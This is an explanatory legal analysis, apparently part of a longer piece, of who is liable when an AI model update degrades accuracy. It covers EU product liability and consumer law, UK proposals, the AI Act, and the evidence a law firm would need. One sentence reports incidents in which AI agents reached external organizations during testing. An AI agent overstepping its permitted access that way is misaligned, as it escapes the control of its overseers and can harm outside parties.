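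Another defense covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove it for some kinds of product. It is unlikely to cover a fall from 96% to 88%, which a test on 100 saved deadlines can reveal. It is more likely to cover a fault like Anthropic's compiler bug, which appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size. But engineers eventually reproduced that bug with ordinary methods, and the defense depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company knew.

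The rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service on or after December 9, 2026. The original text covered products released "after 9 December" and the old directive covered those released before that date, so neither covered December 9 itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

An assistant first sold in 2025 therefore stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product. Product safety rules may set that threshold. If they don't, the update must both change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and increase the risk or change the hazard. An update in April 2027 could bring the assistant under the new rules, but one in April 2026 came too early.

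LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, later updated) lists three member states that had adopted laws implementing the directive by August 2026: Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania. Eight others, including Germany, had published bills. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* adds that Northern Ireland has to implement the directive by the same deadline.

### Disclosure and presumptions

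The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer may have to compile what it holds into a new document, such as a list of every change it made in April. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

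Under the directive, the court presumes that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A wrong date in a model's output looks like a correct one, so a claimant would find it harder to argue that the error is an obvious malfunction.

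Another presumption, which matters more for AI, applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely, without explaining how the model works. The manufacturer can dispute that proof is excessively difficult and can rebut the presumption. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on these presumptions. At a meeting in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers warned that inconsistent national laws would increase litigation.

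### Injury counts, but lost money alone does not

These rules would greatly reduce the vendor's advantage in evidence, but only in claims for losses that the directive covers. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized harm to mental health), damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, any data used for work, and purely financial loss. Only natural persons can claim.

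The law firm therefore has no claim under the directive, because it is a business and its loss is financial. The client has no claim for the lost appeal either, since that loss is also financial. If the client developed clinical depression after losing the appeal, that would be a covered injury, but the client would still have to persuade a court that a wrong filing date made the assistant unsafe rather than just unreliable.

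A patient at the clinic would have a much stronger case. If the update makes the assistant give too short an interval and the patient takes a toxic dose, the patient can claim for treatment, lost income and, where national law allows it, pain and suffering. The vendor cannot exclude this liability by contract. The clinic's failure to check the date does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient, although the patient's own carelessness could.

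The exclusion matters because financial loss is likely to be a common result of AI errors. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive's protection against injury with JPMorgan Chase's warning of October 13, 2026. The bank told customers they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details.

### The dispute over a separate AI liability law

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people and companies that brought fault-based claims outside contract under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. But the directive would not have created a right to compensation for financial loss where national law gave none. The firm would probably have gained little, because its claim is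 mainly contractual.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued on October 22, 2026, about reviving such rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the center-right, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has also called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

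The new product liability rules weaken the comparison with a charger, because they will cover an AI system that injures someone much as they cover a charger. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not give people a right to compensation.

The strongest case for a new law concerns businesses and financial losses. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told Jahangir that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. He was describing concerns that followed incidents in which AI agents reached external organizations during testing. A law written for such incidents might not help a customer whose assistant had become less accurate.

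### The UK's proposals

The UK still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which followed the EU's old rules. In its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms to Parliament, asked whether the Act's definition of "product" should include intangible software. The commission now provisionally thinks it should.

The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes a new definition of "product" that would cover AI systems whether a customer buys them on a disk, inside a device or online. Under the proposals, courts could presume a defect when evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain, and people could claim for destroyed data and for property they use both privately and at work. The commission also proposes a new framework for psychiatric harm. Anyone can comment on the proposals until January 14, 2027.

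These proposals resemble the EU's directive and also concentrate on injury, property and data. They would not help the firm recover a financial loss. The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to change the law.

### Contract and consumer law

EU consumers have clearer rights when a digital service gets worse. Directive (EU) 2019/770, on digital content and services, requires a service to match its contract and to perform as consumers can reasonably expect from services of that type. For a subscription, this duty lasts as long as the contract. If a fault appears during the contract, the trader has to prove that the service met the standard. The consumer can ask the trader to correct the fault. If that fails, the consumer can claim a lower price or, if the fault is more than minor, end the contract.

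The same directive limits deliberate changes that go beyond keeping the service up to standard. The contract has to allow the change and give a valid reason for it, and the trader has to explain the change clearly and make it at no extra cost to the consumer. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the trader has to give advance notice, and the consumer has 30 days to end the contract without penalty. The consumer loses this right if the trader lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the standard, so offering pinned versions can protect the trader as well as its customers.

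Two of Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026 show how these rules might work for a private user in the EU. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, users could still choose a higher setting, so they would probably have had no right to end their contracts on that ground. But they had no setting to turn off the bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. A user could have argued that the bug meant the service no longer met the standard, and Anthropic would have had to prove that it did.

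The law firm is not a consumer because it uses the assistant for its work. Unless its country has extended these protections to businesses, it has to rely on its contract and on national commercial law.

In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, and these standards still apply after an update. A trader who supplies a service must use reasonable care and skill. A chatbot subscription has features of both digital content and a service. When one business supplies a service to another, the law generally adds a similar duty to the contract, and the supplier's standard terms can limit its liability only if the limit is reasonable. A vendor that tested its update carefully might therefore avoid liability for lack of care even if the assistant became worse.

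US law usually gives a vendor more freedom. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a merchant implicitly promises that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. It is often unclear whether online software counts as goods, and even if it does, the seller can usually disclaim that promise with words such as "as is". A specific promise, such as 95% accuracy on deadlines, is much harder to disclaim. If the contract gives the firm no remedy, a negligence or product liability claim may not help, because US courts generally leave purely financial losses from a defective product to contract law.

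Even a successful claim may recover only part of the loss. Commercial software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to a year's fees. If the firm pays $2,000 a month and owes its client $60,000, such a limit would leave it at least $36,000 short.

### Accuracy duties under the AI Act

The AI Act deals more directly with a loss of capability. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. An update that lowered a system's accuracy well below the stated level could therefore breach the Act, even if nobody was harmed.

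These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Stanciuc notes that a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus delayed a core part of the Act. For that package, the Commission proposed latest dates of December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, but those rules do not set a minimum accuracy.

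The list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps courts research and apply the law, but not a law firm's own deadline calculator. The clinic's assistant could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device. Once the accuracy duty applies, breaching it or failing to build in legally required logging could lead a court to presume a defect under the product liability directive. Delaying the duties also delays the help this presumption would give injured patients.

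### Earlier disputes over harmful updates

It is unclear whether any court has decided a claim that an update made a language model worse. The chatbot cases from *Moffatt* to *Starbuck* all concern false statements. The best-known disputes over updates that made a product worse involve phones. In 2018, Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million and Samsung €5 million over updates that reduced the performance of older phones. In 2020, Apple agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $500 million to settle US claims that it had slowed iPhones.

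These disputes support the general idea that a company can owe money for making a working product worse, but they are less useful as guides to a claim over an AI assistant. The Italian authority applied rules on unfair commercial practices, and the US case settled without a final ruling on the customers' rights. Apple had also slowed the phones on purpose, and their owners could measure the speed, whereas a customer cannot test an earlier version of an online assistant once the vendor has withdrawn it.

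### Evidence that the firm would need

The firm's 100 saved deadlines can show more than a fall in the overall success rate. The April version gets 12 of them wrong. The share of those 12 that the March version got right is a rough estimate of the chance that the update caused a similar error in the firm's real work. The table gives this share for three possible results of the paired comparison:

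| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Share of the 12 current errors that are new |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 83% |
| 12 | 4 | 100% |

The bottom row is the weakest evidence that the assistant became worse overall, because four tasks improved, but the strongest evidence that the update caused any particular error. Civil courts in England and the US usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and all three shares of new errors are above 50%. A smaller loss might fail this test. For example, if the update added two errors to four old ones, only a third of the current errors would be new.

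The estimate assumes that the saved tasks resemble the missed deadline and that each version gives stable answers. The firm can check stability by repeating the tasks. It should also rerun the missed deadline on both versions, with the original file and settings. If the March version gives the right date in 30 out of 30 attempts and the April version gives the wrong one every time, the firm hardly needs the percentages to link the error to the update. If both versions give the wrong date equally often, the update probably did not cause the error, though the vendor may still have broken a promise about accuracy.

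Other evidence would help to establish responsibility:

| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, product description and notices of changes | Both | What the vendor promised |
| Model version and settings for each request | Each has part | Whether the vendor or the firm made the change |
| List of changes and records of which server answered | Vendor | Which change caused the error |
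| Test results from before the release | Vendor | Whether the vendor took care, and what it knew |
| The paralegal's corrections | Firm | When the firm knew about the errors |

Some of this evidence could help either side. Anthropic's internal tests had shown slightly worse results before it lowered the default effort. In a lawsuit, a customer could use such results to prove the company knew about the loss, while the company could use them to show it had weighed the loss against faster answers. The paralegal's corrections support the claim that the assistant became worse, but they also show that the firm knew it had to keep checking.

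The EU directive's disclosure rules do not apply to the firm's contract claim, so the firm's access to the vendor's records depends on the contract and ordinary court procedure. As soon as the firm suspects it has a claim, it should ask the vendor in writing to preserve the March version and the logs from April. A court can order the vendor to hand over what it still has, but a version the vendor has deleted may be impossible to reconstruct.
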